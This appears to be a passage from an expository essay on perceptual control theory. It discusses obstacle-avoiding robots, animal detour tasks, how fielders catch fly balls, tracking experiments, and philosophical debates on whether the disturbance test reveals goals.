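A simple robot can escape such traps. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) proved that a point-sized robot on a flat surface can always reach its target or establish that no route exists. The robot needs only its own coordinates, those of the target, a touch sensor, and enough memory for a few numbers.

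Their methods, Bug1 and Bug2, both start by heading straight for the target. A Bug1 robot that hits an obstacle goes all the way round it, recording the point nearest the target. It then returns to that point by the shorter way and heads for the target again. A Bug2 robot follows the obstacle's edge only until it meets the original line from start to target at a point closer to the target than where it hit the obstacle. If it gets back to where it hit without finding such a point, the obstacle encloses either the robot or the target, and the robot stops.

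Either method may take the robot farther from the target than it was at the start. But the distances at which it meets and leaves each obstacle must keep shrinking. The robot needs a memory because a sensor reading of its present distance cannot by itself show whether it has made progress since it hit the wall.

If the wall in the example is very thin, the different methods give these paths:

| Method | What the robot uses | Length of path |
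|---|---|---|
| Shortening the distance | Present distance from the goal | Stops at the wall |
| Bug1 | Coordinates, touch and a few stored numbers | 28 |
| Bug2 | Coordinates, touch and a few stored numbers | 16 |
| Planning with a map | Position of the wall and the goal | 11.7 |

Bug1's 28 units equal Lumelsky and Stepanov's upper bound, which is the straight-line distance plus one and a half times the total perimeter of the obstacles within that distance of the target. But *Multidimensional online robot motion* points out that Bug1's path can be arbitrarily long compared with the shortest one. If the wall ran 3,000 units downwards instead of 3, the shortest route would still be 11.7 units, over the top end, while Bug1 would take the robot more than 6,000 units round the whole wall. The proof also covers only flat surfaces, where a robot at an obstacle can turn only left or right. In three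 dimensions it could go round in infinitely many ways, so the guarantee would not extend to James's frog under the jar.

A robot with a map can head directly for the top of the wall at (5, 3) and then for the goal. Its distance from the goal shrinks the whole way, so a detour requires moving away from the goal only when the robot is already up against the wall. However, a map may be out of date. If someone moves the wall after the robot has planned its path, a robot without touch or sight will run into it, whereas one using Bug2 will follow the wall in its new position.

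### Can a hierarchy of controllers find the way?

Powers's theory includes something like Khatib's higher level, because higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give the example of someone at a front door who moves a hand to press a button, presses the button to ring the bell, and rings the bell so that Aunt Mary will open the door. A commenter on *Behavior*, a LessWrong essay about Powers's 1973 book, applies the idea to a walking robot that meets an obstacle. A higher system changes the reference value for direction, and the systems that control walking carry on as before.

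This explains how Romeo can walk away from Juliet as part of getting to her, but it doesn't explain how the higher system sets the new direction. If that system controlled only his distance from her, it would keep setting the direction to "straight ahead", and Romeo would stop at the wall. It needs a map or a rule like Bug2's. Powers's hierarchy has a level for carrying out procedures, which he called program control, but Powers says in *Behavior* that the book offers very little evidence for the upper levels compared with the lower ones.

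Marken, Mansell and Khatib (a different Khatib) looked for signs of such levels in 16 students in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (2013). The students watched an animation of changing shapes and pressed a mouse button to correct one feature of it: the shape, the direction of motion, or the order of the sizes. When each frame lasted 50 milliseconds, they controlled shape best and order worst. Their control of order improved significantly only when the frame duration increased from 200 to 450 milliseconds. The button press was the same for every feature, so the delay probably came from perceiving the more complex features, as Powers's theory predicts. But other theories could predict the same result, because a shape is visible in one frame and an order of sizes takes several. The experiment also did not test whether higher systems set the reference values of lower ones.

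### Trial and error

Powers's theory also allows for random reorganisation when a persistent error shows that the existing control systems are failing. Powers (2009) says in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* that this would work only if a series of random changes happened to remove the error before the organism died. He concedes that for twenty years he and others had to assume that this would somehow happen.

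Powers found a more efficient method in a 1980 book about the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium cannot steer. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it delays its next tumble, and if the concentration is falling, Powers says, it tumbles sooner. Berg (1988) corrects this last point, noting that the bacterium lengthens its favourable runs but does not shorten the unfavourable ones. Either way, it spends more time swimming in good directions than in bad ones. On a straight line, for example, if runs towards the food last three seconds and runs away from it last one, the bacterium makes two seconds of net progress in every four, and so approaches at half its swimming speed.

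People can do this too. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) describes a demonstration in which the user guides a moving dot to a circle by tapping the space bar. Each tap sends the dot off in a random direction. Users soon learn to tap again at once after a bad turn and to wait after a good one, and on average they reach the circle at least half as fast as if they could steer the dot directly. A 1989 paper by Marken and Powers, reprinted in Marken's *Mind Readings*, models this as control of a perception. The person cannot predict what a tap will do, but can choose whether to keep the result. Control therefore doesn't always need an action with a predictable effect, as long as the system can quickly try again.

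Random turns would eventually get the robot on the grid past the wall as well. Suppose it picks one of the four directions at random and, after any step that takes it farther from the goal, has an even chance of picking again. A run that starts from (4, 0) then has a 1 in 16 chance of clearing one end of the wall. If the wall ran from −7 to 7, the chance would be 1 in 256. The robot can also escape in several shorter runs, but longer walls make escape much harder. The rule favours steps that bring the robot closer to the goal, and the detour begins with steps that take it farther away.

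Reorganisation could have the same weakness. Powers describes a simulation in which 14 control systems each began by affecting all 14 joint angles of an arm. The strengths of these connections changed at random, and each change continued for longer while errors were falling. Eventually each system controlled its own joint with little interference. Partial improvements reduced the error in this simulation, but a partial detour round a wall would increase it. Powers says that his method probably works only in surroundings with certain properties, and that nobody yet knew what those were.

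### Dogs at a fence

Psychologists have put obstacles in front of animals since the beginning of the twentieth century, in what they call *detour tasks*. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) traces these to L. T. Hobhouse, who let dogs see their owners through a window when the only way to reach them was through the door, and to Edward Thorndike, who placed wire or glass barriers in front of chickens and fish. Both thought that a successful detour required more than innate mechanisms, which alone would send the animal straight towards the goal. This doesn't follow, because a fixed rule for following walls, like Bug2's, would also produce detours.

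An animal succeeds if it goes round the barrier to the goal or, in some versions, just reaches round it with an arm. According to *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species*, this may require holding back from the direct approach, planning a route, and probably remembering the goal once it is out of sight. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that chimpanzees, dogs and chicks could all get round wire fences. He attributed such detours to "insight", meaning that the animal grasped the whole problem before solving it.

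But whether an animal passes depends heavily on the arrangement. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that when Köhler put food directly behind a small wire fence, a dog kept pushing against the fence instead of walking round it. According to *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs*, cats and dogs find transparent barriers harder than opaque ones, and dogs and chickens find a detour harder when the goal is close. The cats in that study, unlike dogs, did not improve with practice.

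The effect of closeness makes some sense on the grid. With the goal 6 units away, passing the wall by way of (4, 4) increases the robot's distance from the goal by a fifth. If the goal were just behind the wall at (6, 0), the same detour would more than double that distance, from 2 units to 4.5. An animal reluctant to move away from its goal might take the detour in the first case but not the second.

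Differences between species are therefore hard to interpret. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* cites an experiment in which dogs and squirrels had to go round a pole to reach a bowl of food. The dogs pulled at the leash and whimpered, and some fell asleep, while the squirrels solved the problem at once. Squirrels often have to take detours between branches, so they may have been better prepared for this problem without being better at pursuing goals in general. Few people would conclude that Köhler's dog had no interest in the food just because it behaved much like the filings.

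### Droplets that solve mazes

Some things get round obstacles without anything like Romeo's abilities. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) placed oily droplets at one entrance of a small maze and a source of acid at an exit, and the droplets took the shortest path to the acid. According to *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), the maze's channels were one millimetre wide and filled with an alkaline solution, and the acid source was a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid. Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop* (2010) quotes a news report that the droplets took about a minute, and adds that one went the wrong way twice and corrected itself.

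A droplet moves towards greater acidity because the difference in acidity between its two sides makes its surface tension uneven. The acid cannot pass through the walls, so it spreads along the channels, and the acidity at any point depends on the length of the route to the exit, not on the straight-line distance. A droplet that follows the acidity is therefore in effect shortening its route, and it needs neither a map nor a memory to get round the walls.

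*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* applies related mathematics to robots. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of the values around it, so no point in open space can have a lower value than all its surroundings. A robot that always moves towards lower values therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum. A substance that diffuses between solid walls without reacting forms this kind of field once it reaches a steady state. But the robot's designer has to calculate the field, which requires knowing where the obstacles are.

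Flowing water goes round a boulder for a similar reason. The boulder raises the pressure in front of it, which pushes the water to the sides. Water behind a dam rises until it pours over the top, much as Romeo climbs the wall. But it rises only if more water keeps arriving. A puddle in a hollow stays there, even if the ground just beyond the rim is lower. James's bubbles could also have escaped if he had kept blowing, since the trapped air would have filled the jar and spilled out under the rim.

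### What does an obstacle test show?

James's card was a good choice of obstacle because it blocks the filings but lets the magnetic force through. Similarly, a wire fence blocks a dog but lets it see food on the other side, which may be part of why animals find transparent barriers harder to get round than opaque ones. The walls of the droplets' maze block the acid as well as the droplet, so they change the spread of acid that guides the droplet. A fairer comparison with the filings would use a barrier that let acid through but blocked the oil droplet, which would presumably press against it and stay there.

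A system that fails at an obstacle may still be a controller. The robot at (4, 0) controls its distance from the goal wherever it can move closer. Failure shows that the system had no way past that obstacle in the time allowed. To find out whether the system controls a variable, a tester still has to disturb that variable.

A system that gets round the wall could have used a map, a rule for following walls, a series of random turns, or a field that already bends round the obstacle. Changing the obstacle during the attempt helps to tell these apart. If someone closes the gap a droplet is heading for, the droplet will keep going the same way until the acidity around it changes. A robot using Bug2 will follow the new edge as soon as it touches it, and a robot with an up-to-date map can turn before it gets there.

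## What has the test shown in people and animals?

Psychologists rarely look for controlled variables, but Marken considers research on how baseball players catch fly balls a notable exception. Fielders usually reach the place where the ball comes down, although for most of the flight they can see only the ball's direction and how that direction changes. The ball is too far away for them to use the usual distance cues, such as the growth of its image or the difference between the two eyes' views.

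### What might a fielder be controlling?

In 1968 Seville Chapman suggested in a physics journal that one angle is enough if the ball is coming straight towards the fielder. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, so that tan α is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. Suppose the ball stays in the air for 4 seconds and travels horizontally at 15 metres per second, so that it lands 60 metres away. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, its height after t seconds is 5t(4 − t) metres. Its horizontal distance from a fielder at the landing point is 15(4 − t) metres, so for him

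tan α = t/3

which rises at a steady rate until the ball arrives. For a fielder who stands anywhere else, the rate changes:

| Fielder's position | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 50 m, so the ball will land behind him | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Stands at 60 m, where the ball will land | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Stands at 70 m, so the ball will land in front of him | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
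| Starts at 70 m and runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The running fielder keeps tan α rising steadily and gets to the 60-metre mark at the same moment as the ball. He doesn't need to know where that mark is. If tan α starts to rise faster, he should run back, and if it starts to rise more slowly, he should run in.

The fielder might be controlling *optical velocity*, the rate at which tan α rises, or *optical acceleration*, the rate at which optical velocity changes. For optical acceleration, the reference value would be zero. Marken points out that these are different hypotheses, because many different steady velocities have zero acceleration. In the table, tan α rises by 0.33 per second for the fielder at 60 metres and by 0.29 for the one who runs in. A fielder who started at 70 metres and controlled optical velocity at 0.33 would hurry to the 60-metre mark and wait there.

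The fielder cannot work out from either variable how far to run sideways. The simplest addition is a second control system that keeps the ball straight ahead of him by controlling its lateral displacement.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that fielders cancel optical acceleration, because people are poor at judging acceleration. They also noted that fielders find a ball hit straight at them harder to catch than one hit to the side, even though it requires no sideways control. They proposed that the fielder runs so that the ball's image keeps moving in a straight line up and away from home plate, where the batter stands. This means keeping tan α/tan β constant, where β is the sideways angle between the ball and home plate. The image's path curves down if the ball will drop in front of the fielder and up if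 it will go over his head, and people are very good at seeing curves.

McBeath and colleagues filmed two students from a tower as they caught balls launched from about 50 metres away. In the 28 catches the researchers analysed, 71% of the running paths curved and 75% varied in speed in the way a *linear optical trajectory* requires. Only 3% showed the constant speed the researchers expected from a fielder who cancels acceleration. They excluded three balls launched straight at the students, because the students moved differently for those.

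In a second experiment, the fielder carried a video camera on his shoulder. Marken regards this as the first proper test of Chapman's idea, because it recorded the variable that fielders supposedly control while different ball flights disturbed it. The image's path stayed nearly straight, optical velocity nearly constant, and optical acceleration near zero, so all three variables passed the test. When Marken simulated fielders controlling one variable at a time, optical velocity gave the best fit.

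Balls that the fielder cannot reach are more informative, because successful control removes most of the error that would show what the fielder is controlling. A fielder who cannot run fast enough, like a heater already at full power, cannot remove that error, so it stays in the record. Shaffer and McBeath had published four examples of balls that landed out of reach as support for the linear path. In *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted the three in which the ball clearly landed behind the fielder. The image's path curved downwards throughout, which on the linear-path account should have sent the fielder forwards. But tan α was accelerating, which is the correct cue to run back. Three flights is a small sample, though Shaffer and McBeath had chosen them as representative.

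### Changing the ball's path in mid-flight

A real ball's flight is more or less settled once it leaves the bat, so after that only the fielder can change how fast the angle at which he looks up at the ball rises. In *How soccer players head the ball*, McLeod, Reed and colleagues used virtual reality to change the ball's flight midway. Two amateur footballers wore headsets and each tried to head a virtual ball 480 times. On half the trials, the ball left its normal curve in mid-flight and travelled in a straight line at a steady speed, arriving at the same place and time as it would have on the curve. A player who carried on as before would still have headed it. But the angle would have stopped rising, so a player who was controlling its rise should have run forwards.

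Both players accelerated forwards about a third of a second after the change. They ended up an average of 14.5 centimetres too far forward and missed more headers as a result. One player's success rate fell from 75% to 66% and the other's from 74% to 57%. A player who had worked out the landing point early and gone there to wait would have had no reason to move. McLeod and colleagues acknowledge that a player who kept revising a prediction, always assuming a normal curved flight, might also have run forwards.

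In a second experiment with four players, the ball went to one side and suddenly sped up or slowed down. About 0.3 seconds later, the players moved back if the ball had sped up and forwards if it had slowed down, although they only needed to run sideways. This brought the angle's rate of change back towards what it would have been without the disturbance. McLeod and colleagues also plotted the vertical angle against the sideways angle for each player at each of three landing places. Only three of the twelve plots were straight once the player was running, so a linear path cannot be the general rule.

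The players also differed in how they controlled the sideways angle. Some ran ahead of the ball or kept in line with it, while one let it approach from the side. In their generalised version of acceleration cancelling, McLeod, Reed and Dienes therefore treat the two directions separately. The fielder keeps the vertical angle rising at a decreasing rate, and he runs so that he has to turn at a constant rate, which may be zero, to keep watching the ball. They could not distinguish their simulated fielder's paths from those of real fielders. Because the turning rate can be any constant, the theory fits more people but is also harder to refute.

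Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren published a larger study in 2009, *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*. Eight varsity baseball players and four softball players chased virtual balls around a room 40 feet square, according to Brown University (2010). Some of the balls came down in an impossibly straight line, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010). All three theories (early prediction, the linear path and acceleration cancelling) predict much the same running for a normal flight, but they predict different running for these balls. The players ran as they would if they were cancelling optical acceleration.

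### Pop-ups, Frisbees and toy helicopters

Some real balls also change course. Pop-ups are balls hit very high that come down near the batter. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes some that spin so strongly that their paths form loops near the top. Air resistance keeps reducing an ordinary fly ball's horizontal speed, but these pop-ups gain horizontal speed after the top of their flight. Professional fielders run one way and then the other under them, as one would expect if fielders control an angle that normally leads them to the right place.

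Shaffer, Krauchunas and colleagues (2004), in *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees*, attached small cameras to the heads of two dogs chasing Frisbees, which can swerve at any time. The dogs kept the Frisbee's image moving in a straight line at a steady speed. When the Frisbee changed direction sharply, they held the old line for as long as they could and then started a new one. This extends the linear-path hypothesis to another species, but allowing new segments also weakens the hypothesis, because a series of short straight lines can approximate almost any curve.

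In *Chasin' Choppers* (2013), Shaffer, Marken and colleagues asked people to chase toy helicopters, whose unpredictable flights disturb the rival variables in different ways. They compared the pursuers' movements with simulations and ruled out optical acceleration as the controlled variable. A simulation that controlled optical velocity best matched where people ran, while one that used straight-line segments best matched how the helicopter's image moved.

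This result conflicts with the virtual-reality studies, which favoured acceleration. The tasks differ, since a helicopter doesn't fly like a ball, and supporters of the linear path can object that real balls don't abruptly change speed. The finding that people keep adjusting to what they see during the flight still holds, but there is much less agreement about which variable they control.

### Do fielders predict after all?

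More recently the idea of prediction has returned in a different form. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that fielders continually estimate where and when the ball will land. At launch the estimate of time depends on four quantities:

T = 2sγ̇/(gθ)

Here s is the ball's real size, θ is its apparent size, γ̇ is the rate at which its angle above the horizontal increases, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing real size by apparent size gives the ball's distance, and multiplying that by γ̇ gives its upward speed. A ball thrown upwards at speed v comes back down after 2v/g seconds.

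The predictive formula requires a value for gravity, but a fielder who only cancels optical acceleration doesn't need one. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore changed gravity by 10% in virtual reality. Eleven people (a twelfth was excluded) each chased about 900 balls that landed 3 metres from the runner's starting point. Stronger gravity made people curve farther out when running forwards and run straighter when running back. The predictive simulation reproduced this pattern, but a simulation that cancelled optical acceleration did not. The predictive simulation also matched the runners' speeds slightly better. It accounted for 98% of the variation both sideways and in depth, compared with 94% sideways and 96% in depth for the other simulation.

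Both simulations had six parameters fitted to people's average paths under normal gravity. The predictive one had a seventh, which measured how far people relied on Earth's gravity instead of the gravity they were seeing. Its best-fitting value was 0.19. With this value, gravity 10% stronger than usual would make someone overestimate the flight time at launch by only about 2%, so the theory rests on rather small errors. A value of about 0.5 fitted better when the ball disappeared and people had to press a button at the moment it would have landed. Aguado and López-Moliner attribute this to people relying more on prior knowledge when they can no longer see the ball. The rival simulation still failed when they gave it extra parameters, so its failure was not simply due to having fewer of them.

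This result still largely fits control theory, because the simulated fielder uses a feedback loop. She keeps revising her estimate as she runs, and her movements reduce the estimated distance to the landing point. The controlled variable is a prediction instead of an angle. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the two simulations are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, so their finding does not contradict Fink's. They also did not change any ball's path in mid-flight.

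A review from October 2025, *Computational elements of natural vision*, raises a harder problem for the test. It describes a simulated fielder that uses uncertain estimates of its own position and the ball's to choose the movements most likely to lead to a catch. If the fielder has time to watch the ball throughout, it satisfies all the proposed rules, including the linear path and zero optical acceleration, but it neither measures nor represents any of the angles in them. An angle can therefore stay steady because the fielder is controlling something else. The tester is supposed to check that the system senses the variable, but this is much harder with a running fielder than with a cursor that can be covered with cardboard. The simulation predicts that, for a long ball from behind, the fielder should switch between looking at the ball and looking where it is going, and this prediction could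 help the tester.

None of these rules explains why a fielder sometimes gives up. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that people do not use optical acceleration to judge whether they can catch a ball. Fielders may control one variable while running and use other information to decide whether to run.

### How well does a loop reproduce one person's movements?

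Perceptual control theorists have mostly worked with tracking tasks, where they can measure everything and fit a simulation to one person at a time. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) compared three simulations of someone using a handle to keep a cursor on a moving target. One responded to the target as a stimulus, another, which they called cognitive, calculated the necessary movements in advance and repeated them, and the third was a control loop. They fitted the loop while the target moved regularly, then kept its parameters the same when they made the target irregular and when they also disturbed the cursor. According to Powers, the loop predicted the person's handle movements accurately each time.

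The two rival models had little chance of succeeding, because a stored set of movements cannot follow a target that moves in a new way, and a simulation that responds only to the target cannot correct a disturbance to the cursor. Bourbon and Powers wrote both models themselves. They expected behaviourists to protest that hardly anyone still believed in the stimulus-response version, and they invited critics to supply better models. Their experiment rules out two simple theories, but a theory that combined stored plans with feedback could do as well as the control loop.

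In two other studies, from 1990 and 1996, Bourbon found correlations of .98 between simulated and real tracking movements, even when he retested the person long afterwards. The samples were tiny, with five people over one year in one study and only Bourbon himself over five years in the other. The high correlation is also weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks, because any simulation that tracks the target well will correlate about as highly with the person's movements. For example, if two people track the same target, and each one's errors have 2% of the variance of the target's movement and are unrelated to the other's, their cursor movements will still correlate at .98 because both are following the target.

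Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, used a more demanding comparison. Twenty adults each completed three blocks of 15 one-minute runs, the last of them a week after the others. The simulation had four adjustable parameters:

- the reference value, which is the distance the person tries to keep between cursor and target
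- the delay before the person responds
- the gain
- a damping constant, which makes past output fade

Parker and colleagues fitted these four parameters to each person's first block and used them to simulate the later blocks. A simulation with that many free parameters may fit chance features of the first block, but those would not help it predict movements a week later. Each person's own simulation predicted their movements significantly better than other people's simulations did. The parameters were also consistent within each person, with reliability scores between .88 and .98, where 1 is perfect.

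This is good evidence that the simulation captures something stable about individuals. It is weaker evidence for perceptual control theory in particular, because other engineering models of tracking also include gain, delay and damping. The reference value is the distinctive part, and including it did improve accuracy. Independent replication is also scarce. Two of Parker's co-authors, Bruce Abbott and Warren Mansell, had previously published with Powers and Marken. The fly-ball studies are more independent, but most test feedback control in general rather than Powers's hierarchy.

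### Reversing the handle

In 1989, Marken and Powers found a disturbance that their simulation could not handle. While a person was tracking, the computer reversed the link between handle and cursor without any visible jump, so that a movement that used to reduce the error now increased it. In a simple loop with gain k, the error e normally follows

de/dt = −ke

and shrinks towards zero. After the reversal the minus sign becomes a plus, and the error grows exponentially. If k is 5 per second, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 7.4 millimetres in 0.4 seconds and to 55 millimetres in 0.8.

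In a 1995 note printed with Bourbon and Powers's paper, Powers says that the person and the simulation ran away in very similar ways for about 0.4 seconds. Only the person then regained control. Marken and Powers added a second level of control to the simulation, which sensed the runaway and reversed the direction of the lower level's action. The improved simulation also recovered, and it still worked under the earlier conditions.

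During the brief runaway, the person's own efforts were making things worse. Someone who chose each movement by considering its likely result would presumably have stopped sooner. The recovery is less clear evidence for a hierarchy. Marken and Powers added the second level after they had seen the person recover, so they did not predict the recovery, and another slow process that detects failure and changes the rule would have produced the same delay.

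### Rats, crickets and a goose

When a hungry rat approaches another that is eating, the eating rat usually swerves away. Its dodges vary a good deal in size and direction. Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis argued in *A cybernetic perspective on food protection in rats* (2011) that this variation makes sense if the rat is controlling its distance from the robber. It would move as much as the robber's approach requires, so its movements would vary while the distance stayed fairly constant. *How is a cricket like a rat?* (2012), by Bell and colleagues, treats the dodging of crickets as the same sort of control, though their bodies are very different.

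The distance a dodger keeps from the robber describes what it achieves better than any list of dodges does. As a test, though, the encounter has a weakness: the robber also reacts to the dodger, so it is not an independent disturbance. A dummy robber would be better because an experimenter could stop or reverse it halfway through a dodge. A rat that controlled distance would then cut its dodge short, while a rat that had launched a movement of fixed size would complete it.

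Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen ran a similar test on a greylag goose in 1938. When an egg lies just outside the nest, the goose reaches over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill, moving her bill from side to side to keep the wobbling egg from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she has begun, she keeps drawing her bill back to the nest but stops the side-to-side movements.

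Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the pull is a fixed pattern that runs to its end once started, while contact with the egg guides the steering. The egg's wobbling disturbs its position under the bill, so without an egg the steering has no error to correct. The pull is harder to classify because, although it doesn't depend on the egg, the goose might still be controlling the position of her own bill, with a reference value that moves towards the nest. Removing the egg doesn't disturb the bill's position, so a test would have to disturb the bill itself, for example by gently holding it back during the empty pull.

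### Is the speed-curvature law an illusion?

People slow down in tight bends when they draw or scribble. For many movements, speed rises roughly with the cube root of the path's radius of curvature, which is large where the path is nearly straight. Many researchers treat this *power law* as a clue to how the nervous system plans movement. Marken and Shaffer (2017), in *The power law of movement*, called it a side effect of control and an example of the behavioural illusion.

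Their argument starts from the definition of curvature, which implies that for any smooth movement in a plane

v = D^(1/3) × R^(1/3)

D is calculated from the horizontal and vertical velocities and accelerations, as |ẋÿ − ẏẍ|. The cube root of R is therefore a factor of speed in every movement, whatever makes it. Marken and Shaffer argued that researchers who relate speed to curvature without including D will tend to find an exponent near one third for purely mathematical reasons.

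Zago, Matic and colleagues replied in *The speed-curvature power law of movements* (2018) that the equation does not determine the exponent, because D can vary with R. An ellipse shows this. If a point moves so that x = a cos t and y = b sin t, D is always equal to ab, and speed is exactly proportional to the cube root of R. If the point instead goes round the same ellipse at constant speed, D falls as R rises, their effects on speed cancel, and the exponent is zero. The equation is true of both movements, so it cannot explain why people's drawing resembles one more than the other.

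Marken and Shaffer defended their position in a further paper. Even if their mathematical argument fails, the law relating speed to curvature could still be a side effect. A person drawing an ellipse might control only the pen's position, matching it to a reference position that moves round the ellipse. The law would then come from the way the reference moves or from the mechanics of the arm. Correlations between speed and curvature cannot settle this, but a disturbance might. An experimenter could use a motor to push the pen gently forwards or backwards along its path. If people restored the usual relation between speed and curvature even when this left the pen ahead of or behind schedule, the relation would be a good candidate for a controlled variable. If they returned to schedule instead, they would be controlling position.

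## Does passing the test show that a system has a goal?

A thermostat clearly passes the test for the controlled variable, so if passing shows that a system has a goal, thermostats have goals. Some philosophers and scientists accept this, while others take it as a sign that the test is incomplete.

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They denied that this definition makes every machine purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does count as purposeful, because seeking the target is part of how it works.

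They admitted that this definition was vague, and made it more exact by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning by the difference between an object's present state and its final state. They were not quite consistent about whether purpose requires such feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but classed a snake's strike as purposeful even though it is too fast for the snake to correct. They also classed a bird's soaring as passive, because the energy comes from the air. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in their scheme, so a bird that soared all the way home would not count as behaving purposefully.

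Tolman had already offered psychologists a criterion for purpose that didn't depend on the mechanism behind the behavior. He held that an animal shows purpose if it keeps trying different things until it reaches some end, and gets better at choosing the ones that work. A thermostat meets only part of this criterion, because it corrects errors but never learns.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite and the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff did not require learning. According to *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), Braithwaite looked for movement towards a goal under a variety of circumstances, and Sommerhoff looked for behaviour that changes as reaching the goal requires. Sommerhoff's criterion depends on what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, if the night had been colder, the thermostat would have supplied about as much extra heat as was needed to keep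 the room at the same temperature.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sums up this tradition with Nagel's two marks, plasticity (reaching one outcome by different routes) and persistence (compensating for disturbances). Tugby counts anything that would otherwise prevent the outcome as a disturbance, so Romeo's wall is one. Much of the appeal of these marks is that they would explain purpose entirely in terms of cause and effect, without referring to wants or intentions.

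### Does the definition cover too much?

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, starting with its first definition, which counted any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever the things around it moved. The paper's definition of a goal is nearly as loose. A roof tile that slides off and lands on a car would meet it, because the tile has reached a definite relation in space to another object. Taylor also thought it hard to identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

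In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their earlier paper to which he did not "emphatically object". In an example from the reply, quoted in Cziko's *The Things We Do*, a car chases a man, and the pursuit would look the same from the pavement whether a person or a machine was steering.

Requiring negative feedback excludes the roof tile, which senses no error and corrects nothing. The disturbance test also answers the worry about human purposes fairly well. A thermostat burns gas and warms the walls as well as the air, and its owner may care about any of these. When someone opens a window, gas consumption rises but the air temperature stays the same, so the tester can identify the controlled variable, air temperature, without asking the owner. The result can even differ from what the owner intended, as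 with the badly placed thermostat that kept its own reading at 20 degrees but the room at 18. Similarly, Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people whatever its designer intended.

Taylor also rejected the definition because he thought purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though the belief could be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Repeatedly opening windows to disturb a thermostat would not show that it has such beliefs or desires.

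### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of goals that do not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal. But a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, and people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which could not send them any signals. Definitions based on success have a similar problem. A machine that always overshoots its target never reaches it, but it still differs from a machine that has no target.

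The reference value answers this objection, because a controller senses only the present state and needs no signal from the goal. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 40, and the heater can warm the room only to 25. The room will never reach 40, but the setting, the reading and the error all exist, and the heater stays on full. Likewise, the cat needs only an internal standard for having caught a mouse and a way to sense that it hasn't.

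A tester can find a system's reference value even if the system never reaches it. If a heater is on full in a room at 25 degrees, its thermostat could be set to 30 or 40. If the tester warms the room with other heaters, a thermostat set to 40 will cut back its own heating as the temperature gets close to 40. Helping the system is therefore more informative here than opposing it.

Tugby doubts the related proposal that goal-directed systems contain representations of their goals, because it is hard to see how simple systems could have them. A reference value doesn't have to be a representation. The thermostat's dial setting doesn't have to represent "20 degrees", as long as it makes the heating settle at the right level. But this also makes the reference value less helpful in the case of the cat, because we still have to explain what makes the cat's internal standard a standard for mice.

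Scheffler's other objection is that behaviour fits several goals at once. A cat crouching at a hole might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. That it would pounce if a mouse appeared doesn't show that it is waiting for a mouse, because it would also go after a bowl of cream, and nobody thinks it is crouching there for cream.

Better-chosen disturbances can separate what the cat is waiting for from what it would merely accept. The tester could play recorded scratching from another hole, or move the cream to another room. If the cat follows the scratching but not the cream, its crouching probably has to do with mice. But a clockwork mouse with the right sound and smell would attract the cat too, so the results are also consistent with the cat wanting any small scratching thing. Each new test rules out some descriptions of the goal and leaves others. A psychologist can accept this uncertainty,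 as with any hypothesis. It is a more serious problem for a philosopher who wants behaviour to determine what the goal is, rather than just provide evidence about it.

### Can a disturbance make a goal disappear?

Suppose a philosopher defines a cat's goal by what the cat would do, so that it is crouching to catch a mouse if and only if it would catch one that appeared. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would then abandon the mouse, although catching a mouse had been its goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen gives the example of a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

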